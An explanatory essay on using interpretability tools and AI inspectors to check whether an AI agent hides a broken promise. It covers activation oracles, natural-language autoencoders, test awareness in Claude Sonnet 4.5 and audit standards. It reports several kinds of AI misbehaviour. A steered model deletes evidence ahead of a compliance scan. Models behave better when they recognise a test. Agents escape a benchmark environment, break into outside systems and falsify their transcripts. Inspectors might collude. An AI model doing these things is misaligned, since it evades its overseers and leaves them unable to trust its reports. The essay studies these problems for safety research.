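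In each of these cases, getting a good score was easier than having the property it was meant to measure. A score is therefore better evidence if nobody used it in training. Three of Madsen and colleagues' four measures closely track their training penalties, so the training was partly meant to improve them. The fourth measures whether the words that a named concept favours fit its label, which nothing in the training directly rewards. Steerling-8B scored 3.77 on it, on a scale from 1 to 5.

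## AI systems as inspectors, and who checks them

Even a network designed to be readable contains more than people have time to read. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reports 16 million features in a single model. Spending one minute on each would take one person more than 130 years of full-time work. According to Anthropic, even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, because an SAE treats every position in the text separately. Researchers therefore increasingly use AI systems to inspect networks, and a trade partner who relies on such a system has to decide how far to trust it.

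### Models that label features

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of every neuron in GPT-2, all 307,200 of them. Automated labelling of neurons and SAE features still follows roughly the same steps:

1. Collect passages of text in which the feature is active.
2. Have a language model read them and write a label, such as "references to elections".
3. Give the label to a second model, which predicts where the feature will be active in other passages.
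4. Score the label by how well the predictions match the real activations.

According to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's, although they improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its first attempt.

The scores are also unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested four common ways of scoring labels on two language models. The choice of texts, example passages, labelling model and wording together affected the scores more than the type of SAE did. With three of the four methods, drawing new passages from the same collection of texts changed the ten best-labelled features so much that the new ten overlapped with the old about as much as chance would predict, or less. An inspector who had time to investigate only the tariff agent's ten best-labelled features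 would be choosing them almost at random.

A label can also be accurate but omit an exception. *DECODE* (2026) describes a feature that is active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. Each label seemed fine individually, and an expert noticed the exception only by comparing the two features. In the tariff agent, a feature labelled "elections" might leave out close elections.

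The models that judge explanations make mistakes too. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports on a review of 100 explanations that an AI judge had scored zero. Only about 27% were clear errors by the model that wrote them. In most of the other cases, the reference label was poor or the judge was wrong.

### Agents that run experiments

A labelling model bases its label on the passages it sees, but an agent can create new inputs to test its guess. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes an early example, MAIA, which studies image networks by choosing among interpretability tools, generating test images and revising its hypotheses. If a neuron responds to photographs of dogs on grass, such an agent could test it on an image of a dog indoors.

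Using MAIA is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that it cost $65 to have MAIA describe 100 neurons in one image network and $116 for 100 in another. At those prices, describing 16 million features would cost between $10 million and $19 million. *AnyBottle* (2026) calls MAIA impractical for a dictionary of thousands of entries but affordable for a handful, so a cheaper method has to choose which entries MAIA describes.

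Anthropic's 2025 investigator agent examines a whole model instead of one neuron. In one run, the agent used interpretability tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. Anthropic found that the agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses and struggled to keep track of long investigations, which helps explain why a single agent seldom won the auditing game.

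Researchers often evaluate such agents by whether they reproduce published findings. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show how this can mislead. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, gave it the components of circuits from six published analyses and had it work out what each component does. It ran about 14 tool calls per component, and GPT-5 judged whether its conclusions matched the published ones. The agent seemed competitive with human experts, but so did a version that received a fixed set of results and could not run experiments.

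Some of the published answers were questionable. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous word, but on 150 new passages the head attended most to that word only 42% of the time. Claude also already knew some of the answers. Without running an experiment, it could list the heads in the circuit for indirect object identification and describe their roles, although it never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis. For another task, it could guess a mechanism much like the published one.

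Claude did use the evidence to some extent. When Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones, its accuracy on indirect object identification fell substantially once more than 70% of the results were scrambled. Below that level, either memory or a real ability to discount the scrambled results could explain its success. Nobody has published the tariff agent's decision rule, so an inspector that does well on famous circuits may do much worse on that agent.

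### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about activations directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to inspect. They write a prompt that contains a question and some placeholder symbols. At each placeholder, they add an activation vector v from the inspected model to the oracle's own activations h, after scaling v to the same size:

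h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The trade partner could insert the agent's activations from a month before an election into the oracle and ask, "Is the agent about to raise tariffs?" The oracle then outputs its answer in ordinary text.

The oracle trains on about a million examples whose answers researchers know from the original text. In roughly 600,000 of them, it must reproduce the words just before or after the activations. In the others, it must answer questions about instructions the model received, or yes-or-no questions such as whether a film review is positive.

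In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. It also beat earlier white-box methods on two other secrecy tests. But it is often wrong, and because nobody trained it to express uncertainty, its wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones.

The oracle may get some answers right by reconstructing the nearby text. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested this by giving a model complete maths problems and versions with a necessary number missing, then finding phrases that occurred in its reasoning about both, such as "That means we only need to". The words were identical, but the model's internal state should have differed. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never recognised that information was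 missing. In a separate set of questions, about half of its answers were vague. In one notable success, a model was steered slightly towards talking like a pirate, and the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the model's output.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes better training conversations and activations from several layers at once to reduce these problems.

### Turning activations into text and back

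Oracles need training questions with known answers, which are hard to obtain for what a model is privately representing. Natural-language autoencoders avoid this requirement. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. A verbaliser turns activations h into a description, and a reconstructor uses only the description to produce an estimate ĥ of the activations. Their joint score is

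1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

Both models first learn from summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a model would be attending to as it read a passage, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning aimed at reconstruction then raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

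The descriptions contain many invented details. For example, the verbaliser's description of a passage about Korean history named a historical source the passage did not mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for the autoencoder trained on Claude Opus 4.6, the accuracy of claims was 64% for themes, 28% for names and other entities, and 24% for finer details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes and for claims that recur at neighbouring words. These figures cover only claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check. There is no similar figure for claims about what the model intends.

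A false description can still get a good reconstruction score. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compared an autoencoder trained normally with one trained on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. Their reconstruction scores were close, at 0.70 and 0.68, but only 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims and 0.7% of the second's were plausible. Reinforcement learning had made the normal autoencoder less accurate, lowering its share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

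One possible reason is that the last paragraph of each description, which usually quotes the final word correctly, carries most of the useful information. The false statements may also vary with the text in ways the reconstructor learns to decode. The experiment used a small model and little data, and Anthropic's larger autoencoders are clearly more accurate. Still, the trade partner could not rely on the score to distinguish a truthful description of its tariff agent from an invented one.

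The method has helped in audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave it to an AI agent investigating a version of the model from the 2025 auditing game. The agent could find the underlying cause of the model's behaviour without access to the model's training data, which agents could not reliably do with earlier tools. An SAE did not help. The autoencoder seems better at suggesting what to investigate than at identifying causes, since it did not help predict which edits would change a model's behaviour in the CHIVE experiments.

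### The regress of trust

Suppose the trade partner asks an AI inspector about the tariff agent and the inspector reports no election clause. How much the partner should believe this depends on a chain of reasoning:

1. The report is good evidence only if the inspector would probably have found a clause had there been one.
2. The inspector is also a network, and nobody has tested it on this agent's possible secrets.
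3. Whether it would have found the clause is therefore a question about how a network behaves in an untested situation, which is what the partner wanted to know about the agent in the first place.
4. If the partner asks another network to check the inspector, the same question arises about that network.

The chain of inspectors has to end at something the partner trusts for a reason other than inspection. People have a similar problem with human experts, and usually rely on their track records. An AI inspector can build a track record faster than any person, because researchers can run it on thousands of planted networks. But this success may not carry over to an agent with a different training history.

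The partner can at least choose or train its own inspector, so it need not rely on one built to deceive it. But even careful training can cause blind spots. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of a model to hint at a secret word, then trained oracles on those copies' activations. They expected each oracle to become a specialist in its own copy.

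The opposite happened. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on copies with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same secret only 35%. Simple probes could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to report it. If the partner trained an oracle on the tariff agent to understand it better, the oracle might learn to overlook whatever was peculiar to that agent.

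### Testing claims by intervention

The partner can test an inspector's claim by changing the network and watching what happens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this while Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot. The verbaliser's description suggested that Claude planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered Claude with the difference between them. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

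In another case, Claude had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. Editing the description to replace the reward with a penalty made odd answers more common than steering in a random direction did. This is better evidence that the description had captured something Claude was using, because the edit did not simply insert the new answer, as the mouse edit may have done. But the behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of Claude.

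Intervention can give misleading results too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that some causal methods produce explanations even for random networks. The partner also needs a claim specific enough to suggest an edit, such as that the tariff agent pays attention to elections. A report that the agent has no hidden clause gives the partner nothing specific to edit.

### Simpler inspectors

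A linear probe is much easier to understand than an oracle, and it cannot invent a historical source. It can also be more accurate. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* compares the two at detecting when a model has changed its answer to please the user. The probe had an AUROC of 0.77 and the oracle 0.60, but the probe's score was probably inflated because it was tested on its own training examples.

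But a probe can detect only what its training examples teach it to detect, and the trade partner has no examples of the agent acting on a secret clause. The partner could train a probe to detect close elections instead, but it would respond to honest agents too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that linear tools may miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. The partner would know more about how a simpler inspector works but could use it to check for fewer things.

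### Several inspectors at once

Suppose three inspectors each miss 10% of agents with a hidden clause, and the partner rejects any agent that at least one of them flags. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same agent with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Now suppose that half of each inspector's misses come from a blind spot they all share. That blind spot hides 5% of the faulty agents from everyone. Each inspector misses another 5% for reasons of its own, so the joint miss rate is

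0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05/0.95)³ ≈ 5%

Adding inspectors with the same blind spot could never push the combined miss rate below 5%. When a betrayal costs 10,000, as in the earlier trade example, the partner can tolerate a miss rate of only about 0.18%. The independent inspectors would stay within that limit, but those with a shared blind spot would exceed it by a factor of nearly 30. False alarms also add up. If each inspector independently flags 10% of honest agents, the partner will turn away 27% of them.

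Models from different companies may not be independent inspectors. In Haklay and colleagues' study, both Claude and GPT-5 could recall the published circuit, so they might agree because they had learned from the same paper. Activation oracles usually start as copies of the model they inspect, so they share its knowledge. Human reviewers can be influenced too. One expert in *DECODE* read the machine's suggested labels first, then searched the examples for the patterns those labels described. Inspectors are more likely to have different blind spots if they use different methods and form their judgements separately.

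The partner can look for shared blind spots by planting faults in agents. If 5% of agents with planted faults get past all three inspectors, a test with 59 of these agents has a 95% chance of including at least one that all three miss. But the test would not reveal a blind spot for a kind of fault that nobody planted. Capable inspectors might also collude with one another or with the agent they are inspecting, and then their agreement would be worthless as evidence.

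### Findings that a simple program can verify

If an inspector gives the partner a concrete example of a breach, the partner can check it without trusting the inspector. Suppose the inspector supplies a month's documents in which the partner complied but the agent raises tariffs anyway. The partner can run the agent on those documents and use a few lines of code to compare the result with the agreed rate. Anthropic's red-teaming agent similarly supplies examples, but a person checks them. It holds hundreds of conversations with a model and passes on the suspicious ones for review. Anthropic reports that the agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours.

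A clean report is harder to verify than an accusation, which the partner can accept even from an inspector it distrusts. The partner can confirm that the agent kept its promise in every month the inspector tried, but that is ordinary testing and doesn't cover the remaining months. To cover those, the inspector would have to supply a proof. A small program can check each step of a proof, so the partner would not need to trust the system that wrote it. For now, such proofs work only for very small networks, so the partner still has to trust an inspector that reports no problems in a large agent.

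### Checks without a learned judge

Some tests check an inspector's work using only a fixed calculation. Haklay and colleagues developed one for inspectors that sort attention heads into groups with the same function. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the network's output. They swapped the weights that determine where each head attends, separately swapped those that determine what it copies, and measured the change in the network's predictions on 40 examples. They then scored each grouping from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are interchangeable within groups but not between them.

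Across five tasks, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the human experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The AI agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, better than random but mostly worse than the experts'. The scoring did not require a person or model to judge whether an explanation sounded right.

However, the test does not check the inspector's description of each group. A set of heads in the tariff agent would get the same score whether the inspector described them as detecting elections or storms at sea. The result also depends on the 40 examples, and heads that are interchangeable in ordinary months might behave differently before an election. A deductive estimator could assess the promise itself without a learned judge, but researchers do not yet have one that works reliably even on very small trained networks.

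## How developers use inspection today and what they claim for it

Developers already inspect models before release, without waiting for such an estimator. Much of what Anthropic has published about these inspections concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A tariff agent with this ability could keep the agreement in tests and break it in real months.

### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

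A system card is the report a developer publishes on how it tested a new model. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that in scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, it often said it was probably being tested. It rarely misbehaved after saying so. The researchers wanted to know whether it also recognised tests without mentioning them, and whether it would behave worse if it did not recognise them.

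They trained an SAE on one of the model's middle layers and used it to compare an early version of the model with the finished one. On the misconduct scenarios, the ten features whose activity had grown most included several for fake or fictional content. One of these is associated with words such as "fake" and "suspicious". On ordinary documents, the activity of these features had hardly changed.

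The researchers also amplified the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4. For each possible next word, they took Sonnet 4.5's score and added the amount by which it exceeded Sonnet 4's. The amplified model's output identified tests more often and earlier. In one scenario it identified a test that the real Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned, which is weak evidence that the real model had some trace of the same recognition.

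For the main experiment, they chose 14 directions that might represent test awareness. Ten were SAE features, and four were differences between the activations on contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from each direction in 100 scenarios.

Without steering, the model misbehaved in none of the 100 scenarios and mentioned a test in more than 80. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, usually in one to five scenarios and at most in eight or nine. Ten random SAE features, suppressed as strongly as the chosen ones, produced no misbehavior, so the increase was probably not just damage from steering.

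In one scenario, the model works for a company and has been sharing the company's trade secrets with students. A compliance scan is due, and a maintenance window would let the model delete the evidence without leaving a record. The unaltered model refused to delete it and did not mention a test. With one direction suppressed, the model finished its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The unaltered model may therefore have refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so.

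In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised misconduct from zero to at most a few cases, but misconduct stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

### What the suppression experiment established

The researchers tuned the steering to produce the largest effects they could get without making the model incoherent, so the highest rate, 8 or 9%, does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. Anthropic emphasises that even this rate was no higher than Sonnet 4's rate of about 11%. With only 100 scenarios, a gap of two or three points could easily be chance. The research-sabotage scenarios give better evidence of improvement, because Sonnet 4 misbehaved in more than 40% of them.

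The features also do not explain much of the model's ordinary behaviour. Anthropic collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version and found that the natural activity of four features predicted which responses would be misaligned better than chance, but only weakly. The directions might also mix test awareness with ethical restraint. Anthropic thinks this is less likely, because the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad conduct, but it cannot rule it out.

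Anthropic found no sign that the model was strategically deceiving its testers. It suspects instead that recognising a test reminds the model of its principles. A comment in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*, a discussion of the card, points out that a model with a hidden plan would usually misbehave only very rarely, so everyday good behaviour is weak evidence against such a plan. Likewise, suppressing the tariff agent's awareness of tests would reveal no breach unless some test months came before a close election.

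### Findings without an answer key

Researchers had not planted a known behavior in Sonnet 4.5, so they could not count what the inspection missed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model's underlying beliefs are unobservable, which leaves nothing to score their readings of test awareness against. They instead checked that the readings varied as expected. Signs of test awareness appeared more often in tests than in real use, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. These results support the method but do not establish its miss rate or false-alarm rate.

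Models with planted traits could supply the missing answers. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project, similar to Anthropic's, that trains models to act differently when evaluated. But planted traits may again be unusually easy to find.

Some findings are easier to check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues converted its activations into text, which suggested that the model kept treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers could see this fault in the data itself, so the finding did not depend on trusting the tool.

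The Sonnet 4.5 findings had a less definite use. Anthropic released the model, called for more realistic tests, and recommended that white-box audits be standard in safety testing before release. It also conceded that even perfectly understanding how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not be enough to be confident about how it behaves in real situations.

### System cards in 2026

Anthropic has since made the practice a routine measurement. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the evidence of test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the interpretability readings connect the awareness to a particular choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored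 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic does not say how the awareness changed those choices. If it made the model behave better, the audit results are too favourable, and readers need to know by how much. The Sonnet 4.5 study, despite its limits, included an attempt to measure this.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 cites a different reason, greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, for raising its overall estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In three of these incidents, Claude models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit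 of a narrow task. Earlier system cards had described both faults. A trade partner could likewise learn from an audit that the tariff agent tends to rationalise, but not when this would lead to a breach.

### Investigations and production monitors

Investigators cannot always inspect a model's internals. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) examines the published investigations. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had looked for ways to falsify these transcripts, and METR found successful small-scale falsification in about 7% of those it evaluated. METR could not run the main model involved. METR's 91-page report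 does not contain the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic", and Henry found that OpenAI's own report does not either.

Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. For example, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

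This is one of Lindsey's reasons for redirecting Anthropic's interpretability team. The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigating incidents and building monitors that read activations while a model is in use. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

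Even a fairly accurate monitor can raise many false alarms at a large developer's scale. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 involves serious misconduct, and a monitor catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of all other conversations. In 10 million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 bad ones and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. The developer would need a second check to separate the real alarms from the false ones.

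The same monitor would suit the tariff agent better. With one decision a month, a 1% false-alarm rate means a false alarm about every eight years. The partner could ask for a delay whenever the monitor went off, but would still have to make sure that the monitor was connected to the agent actually in use and that nobody had trained the agent to evade it.

### What practitioners expect from inspection

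In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published one of the most hopeful forecasts. He expected something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, as Hendrycks and Hiscott report in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Such a scan is attractive because it could reveal faults that the model's answers conceal. According to the online reference Longterm Wiki, Anthropic aimed to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Judging by Lindsey's account, it had not reached that target by December 2026. It is also unclear how anyone would confirm success, since nobody knows how many problems a real model has.

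Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that inspection will not reliably find deceptive AI. An inspector can find evidence of deception, but proving that there is none seems extremely hard, because the inspector can't tell whether a mechanism is absent or was just missed. It also isn't clear that understanding 90% or even 99.99% of the network would be enough. Nanda still wants inspection to be one of several imperfect defences, because it can catch some things that behavioural tests miss.

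One reply is that someone who understood 99.9% of a network could run only the part they understood. This would solve the problem for a trade partner, who could insist on receiving the stripped-down agent. But current explanations are nowhere near good enough, and the exact sizes of the coefficients in an SAE's reconstruction may carry information that the labels leave out. Another reply is that inspection only has to show whether deception is common and rising or rare and falling. That might be enough for a developer deciding whether its training is on course, but not for a trade partner, because a single hidden clause can ruin an agreement.

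Nanda's team has changed its work accordingly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, describes a move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, with regular experiments to measure progress. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* uses the Sonnet 4.5 study as its first example. The argument for the change is that researchers soon find out whether a tool works when they have to solve a practical problem with it, whereas an appealing explanation of a circuit can go unchallenged for years. But solving such problems may not bring anyone closer to certifying a network's future choices.

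Hendrycks and Hiscott go further and argue that reverse engineering is the wrong approach. They compare it to forecasting the weather by following every molecule. A network whose weights fill terabytes, they argue, is unlikely to have an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind, and one that short would have to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also cite the poor record of interpretability research. In one 2020 test, maps that supposedly showed which parts of an image a network relied on barely changed when researchers set some of its layers to random values. Google DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many neurons, and measure and adjust broad traits such as honesty.

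Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases describes the trade partner's problem well, but their method does not solve it. As with persona vectors, an agent made more honest in general can still be dishonest in a particular case. Nor does a person have to be able to grasp a whole explanation if a computer can check it, as with the compact proofs. In practice the two approaches already overlap. The Sonnet 4.5 study used SAE features alongside directions from contrasting prompts, and those directions are close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

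Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenges this pessimism most directly. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to find the circuit that first persuaded many researchers of superposition, but now thinks they misread it. In Cammarata's view, most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things began by detecting one concept and then came to detect others connected to it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters.

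In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. OpenAI's 2023 project to explain the neurons of GPT-2, which Cammarata started, had found only about 1.7% of them interpretable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that this work particularly interested OpenAI's chief executive while the company was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

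If the result holds up, inspectors could study a network's own neurons without first training an SAE, and would no longer get different dictionaries from different random seeds. But the percentages depend on the threshold below which the researcher ignores an activation, as Cammarata acknowledges, and a rare exception might depend on weak activations. In a network with a million neurons, leaving 2% unexplained would mean 20,000 neurons. Even if inspectors knew what each neuron responds to, they would still have to work out how the neurons combine to set a tariff.

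### What an audit report would have to contain

A trade partner or regulator needs something more definite than a developer's general confidence in its tools. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* sets out eight requirements for an audit of a model's internals. Experts in the relevant field define the safety property, and technical auditors then locate and validate the circuits responsible for it. The auditors translate the explanation into that field's terms, estimate how much it covers, and check that any correction lasts and has no harmful side effects.

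For the tariff agent, the auditors would report coverage by listing which parts of the network they examined and in what kinds of month. They should also report what share of planted election clauses they caught, since they could examine every part and still fail to recognise a clause. To validate a circuit, they would have to show on new months that changing it changes the tariffs as predicted, and that changing the rest of the network does not. Persistence means the findings still hold after the committer updates the agent. If the auditors removed an election clause, they would have to check that further training did not bring it back.

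The Sonnet 4.5 study meets these requirements only in part. Its SAE covered one layer, and Anthropic gave no estimate of what the search might have missed. The suppression experiment, with its random controls, is reasonable evidence that some of the directions affect behaviour, but Anthropic says it does not yet understand the mechanism. The results also may not persist from one version of a model to the next. In an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, suppression increased misconduct much more, in some cases beyond Sonnet 4's rate, so an audit of that version would have given the wrong figures for the model Anthropic released.

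*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* concludes that current methods fail two of the eight requirements. They cannot automatically locate circuits in large models, and they cannot faithfully translate findings into the terms of a field such as medicine or law while stating how much the translation covers. The trade partner needs methods that can do both.

### Deployment without an explanation

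Perhaps a regulator should not ask for an explanation at all. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that understanding a system's mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for permission to use it. Hospitals let surgeons operate without knowing how the surgeons' brains work, and rely instead on exams, supervision, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. Understanding can also fail to help. One clinical study cited in the paper found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect hazards in a model's internal activations and how well the model's output dealt with them.

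Konrad and colleagues would authorise each use of a model separately, and only if it passes six yes-or-no checks:

- Real use stays within a stated domain.
- Someone can check the outputs independently.
- Monitoring continues after release.
- A named party is responsible.
- People affected can appeal.
- There is a procedure for withdrawing permission.

A single "no" blocks authorisation, however good the other answers are. Existing practice is often far from this standard. Konrad and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States included a forward-looking study of performance after release.

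The comparison with surgeons is weaker when the designer may be an adversary, since nobody builds a surgeon to pass the exams and then fail one chosen patient. But monitoring and withdrawal can still make a trade agreement worthwhile, because they limit the damage from a breach. In the earlier example, trade with an honest agent pays 3, staying out pays 1, and one agent in ten is a disguised betrayer. If a betrayal costs 100, the partner should not trade without an inspection. Suppose the partner could see every tariff change and leave the agreement within a month, so that a betrayal cost only 5. Trading without any inspection would then pay

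0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2

on average, which is better than staying out. Tariffs suit this approach because they are public and a government can reverse them. If the promise were never to launch a surprise attack, the first breach could do most of the harm before anyone had time to withdraw.
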